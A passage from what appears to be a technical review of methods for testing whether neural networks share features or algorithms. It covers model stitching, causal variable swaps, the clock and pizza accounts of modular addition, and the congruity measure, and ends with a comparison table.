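With connectors trained on labels, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training began from the direct-matching solution and moved away from it, so a poor starting point was not the cause. Between transformers, which have 12 blocks, both accuracy-based methods did little better than the 8.3% expected from guessing.

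Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually distinguish the output of label-trained connectors from the receiver's normal activations, often perfectly. This supports the explanation that Hernandez and colleagues favored but could not confirm. The activations produced by direct matching looked normal when it gave high accuracy.

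The critics disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity think a failure of label-trained stitching can still provide evidence that two layers are not functionally similar, presumably because this kind of stitching succeeds so easily. Smith and colleagues reply that training may have missed a connector that exists. Their own stitching with random clusters failed in the early layers, but they trained for only 20 passes through the data and did no tuning. Their reply therefore seems fair unless the researcher has searched hard for a connector.

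Direct matching is linear predictivity followed by a test of behavior, which can reveal a missing feature even when the predictivity score is high. In the two-feature example, an easy-only network predicted 91% of the multi-task network's variance. Stitching it into the multi-task network just before the output would produce correct answers about the easy feature but chance-level answers about the hard one.

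### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to detect when networks rely on different information. For each training picture, they adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activations in the sender as the picture does. They train the connector on these inputs to match the receiver's own response to them, then test it on ordinary pictures.

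Suppose the sender recognizes only color and the receiver only digits. For a 3 on a green background, the altered input might be green noise. The receiver detects no 3 in it, so the connector never learns to map green to 3, and the stitched network fails on ordinary pictures.

In one experiment, four sender networks were stitched into a receiver network trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network first trained without labels, and one trained on images in which a colored pixel indicated the class. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver in the deep layers. With the altered inputs, agreement fell more steeply the more a sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it quickly reached chance for the network trained on images with the colored pixel.

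The test may be too strict. Networks often ignore differences that never occur in real photographs, and two copies may ignore different ones even if they use the same features on real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues found much higher agreement between networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, which fits this concern. They acknowledge that no true measure of functional similarity exists to check their results against.

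### Stitching in both directions

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* gives stitching an exact meaning. Usable information is the amount by which a representation lets a predictor from a chosen family reduce its error. Here the family consists of the receiver's later layers, with or without one of the allowed connectors in front. Let $L_{\text{stitched}}$ be the average error with the best allowed connector, and $L_{\text{receiver}}$ the receiver's own. Then

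$$\max\left(0,\; L_{\text{stitched}} - L_{\text{receiver}}\right)$$

equals the usable information about the label that the receiver's representation has and the sender's lacks.

A value of zero shows only that the sender has everything the receiver has. The sender might also have something the receiver lacks, so the paper requires a second stitch in the other direction and uses the lower of the two accuracy ratios as the score. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks, the two directions often gave quite different results.

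The paper illustrates the asymmetry with the input and output of a single layer. The input can always stand in for the output, because the layer converts one into the other, but the reverse is likely to fail if the layer discards information. Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry, with late layers able to stand in for early ones. Their connectors were too simple to compute what several layers compute, and the detail that late layers discard probably wasn't needed to identify the class. The result of a stitch therefore depends on the allowed connectors and the task as well as on the networks.

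Similarity also depends on how detailed the task's classes are. The paper tested the same CIFAR-100 networks on 100 detailed classes and on 20 broader ones, and nearly every pair of layers was at least as similar on the broad classes.

When color and digit always coincide, testing both directions does not solve the problem, because each network has all the information about the label that the other has. Smith and colleagues also swapped senders and receivers, and the digit network raised the color network's accuracy at some layers.

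### Swapping one variable between networks

A causal test changes a candidate feature inside each network and checks whether behavior changes in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues did this within single networks, where they knew both features. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends the idea to pairs of networks.

In Grant's main task, a network receives between 1 and 20 objects, one at a time, and must then produce the same number of responses. The method learns a rotation of each network's activations that gathers the information about number into a few coordinates. Grant runs one network on, say, seven objects and the other on three, then copies those coordinates from the first network into the second. If both represent number the same way, the second should now respond seven times. The rotations must work for swaps within each network and for swaps between them in both directions.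 The final score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

Swaps worked well between recurrent networks that differed only in their random seeds. They also worked for these networks' input embeddings (the vectors that represent each type of input), even though RSA gave the embeddings a low score. The low score was partly due to the rank correlation, because the RSA score was near its ceiling with an ordinary correlation.

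RSA and CKA suggested more similarity between the hidden layers of recurrent networks and Transformers than the swaps did. These Transformers recount the objects at every step instead of storing a running total, so changing the activations at one step doesn't change the count. Both kinds of network compute the number of objects, so the failed swaps reflect a difference in how they store it.

The main limit of such tests is that they cover only features a researcher has already thought of. To swap the number variable, Grant had to specify in advance how a network should behave if the number were different. A feature that nobody has named can differ completely between the networks without affecting the result. Grant's method can also swap everything relevant to behavior at once, without naming any variable, but the result then gives little evidence of which features match. The method also does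 not guarantee that the swapped coordinates are free of irrelevant activity.

### Modular addition and two proposed algorithms

Some tasks are small enough that people can work out the algorithm a trained network uses. The best-studied is modular addition, which gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$. On a clock, for example, $p$ is 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks represent each number $a$ as a point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on each of several circles, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and $k$ is a whole number, called the frequency, that differs between circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circles of this kind.

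In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying its inputs, and scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. In the "pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

which lies at half the desired angle. The network then doubles the angle, and the score becomes

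$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center and gives no information about the answer. Using several circles compensates for this. A pizza network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

The factor also makes it possible to tell the algorithms apart by their outputs. Zhong and colleagues used a measure that is near 0 when the correct answer's score depends mainly on $a-b$, and near 1 when it doesn't. It was 0.17 for a Transformer whose attention, the step that combines the inputs, was fixed and uniform, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. For single circles in the first network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula 75%. *Modular addition without black-boxes*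 (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by listing the layer's outputs for all inputs, which shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

Two later papers argue that these networks have much more in common. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that first-layer neurons in both kinds of network compute roughly $\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\psi)$ before the nonlinearity. If the two shifts $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are equal, this expands to

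$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\varphi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\varphi.$$

In the pizza representation, every neuron with the same frequency combines the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of networks and found that the shifts were nearly equal with both kinds of attention. They also analyzed a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Within one of its frequencies, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, as in a pizza network. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible but does not arise naturally.

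The shifts were unrelated in a feedforward network that received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, so its neurons combined four quantities, the separate coordinates of $a$ and $b$. The midpoint is a linear function of these four, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both representations in one family.

McCracken and colleagues describe the shared algorithm more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together single out one. Their bound implies that with $p = 59$, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of its own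 score.

The evidence for a common first layer is strong, but the networks may still process that layer differently, given the difference between 0.17 and 0.85 in the outputs. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on how much detail one counts as part of the algorithm.

Similarity scores could easily be low despite what these networks share. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so two pizza networks with no frequency in common have a CKA and a linear predictivity of zero before the first nonlinearity. For $p = 59$ there are 29 distinct frequencies, and if each network uses five of them at random, with equal variance, the expected CKA is 5/29, or about 0.17. Yet the two networks follow the same procedure, because renumbering the inputs turns any one frequency into any other. They have the same features only if "a position on some circle" counts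 as the same feature at every frequency.

### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first describing it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two algorithms count as the same depends on the chosen level of detail, as in the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms, and their definition makes that level explicit.

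The procedure first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. It then tests whether a variant of network A is closer to A or to network B, using linear predictivity in both directions, and does the same for variants of B. If the algorithms are the same, a variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if variants are always closer to their own original.

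The first test used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Sun and Toneva built each algorithm into a Transformer and made 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting.

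The second test used language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found one mechanism in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models.

A third test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and punctuation marks, and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending marks, which depend heavily on grammar.

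The first test is convincing because the algorithms are known, but nobody trained those networks independently. In the second, the two families also differ in architecture and training data, which could explain the low congruity between them. Using the method also requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task, and for the language models that knowledge came from earlier attempts to interpret them. The method's main advantage over a raw similarity score is that it measures how much representations vary when the algorithm stays the same, and compares the difference between two networks with that variation.

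### What each test can confirm and miss

| Test | What a positive result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching, connector trained on labels | The receiver can do the task with information from the sender | Completely different features that sort the inputs into the same classes |
| Stitching in both directions | Neither network has usable information about the label that the other lacks | Different features that coincide in the data |
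| Direct matching | The sender can reproduce the receiver's normal activations well enough for the task | Shared features that a linear map can't convert, and different features that coincide in the data |
| Stitching with altered inputs | The sender preserves the information that the receiver relies on | Shared features in networks that ignore different unnatural changes to the input |
| Swapping a chosen variable | Both networks use that variable, in interchangeable form | Every feature that nobody thought to test |
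| Matching sparse autoencoder entries | The networks share particular directions in activation space | Shared features that the autoencoders recover unreliably, and differences in how the networks use them |
| Working out the algorithm | The networks follow the same procedure at the chosen level of detail | Differences below that level; large networks are mostly out of reach |
| Congruity | The networks differ no more than variants of one algorithm do | Different algorithms whose representations happen to be similar |
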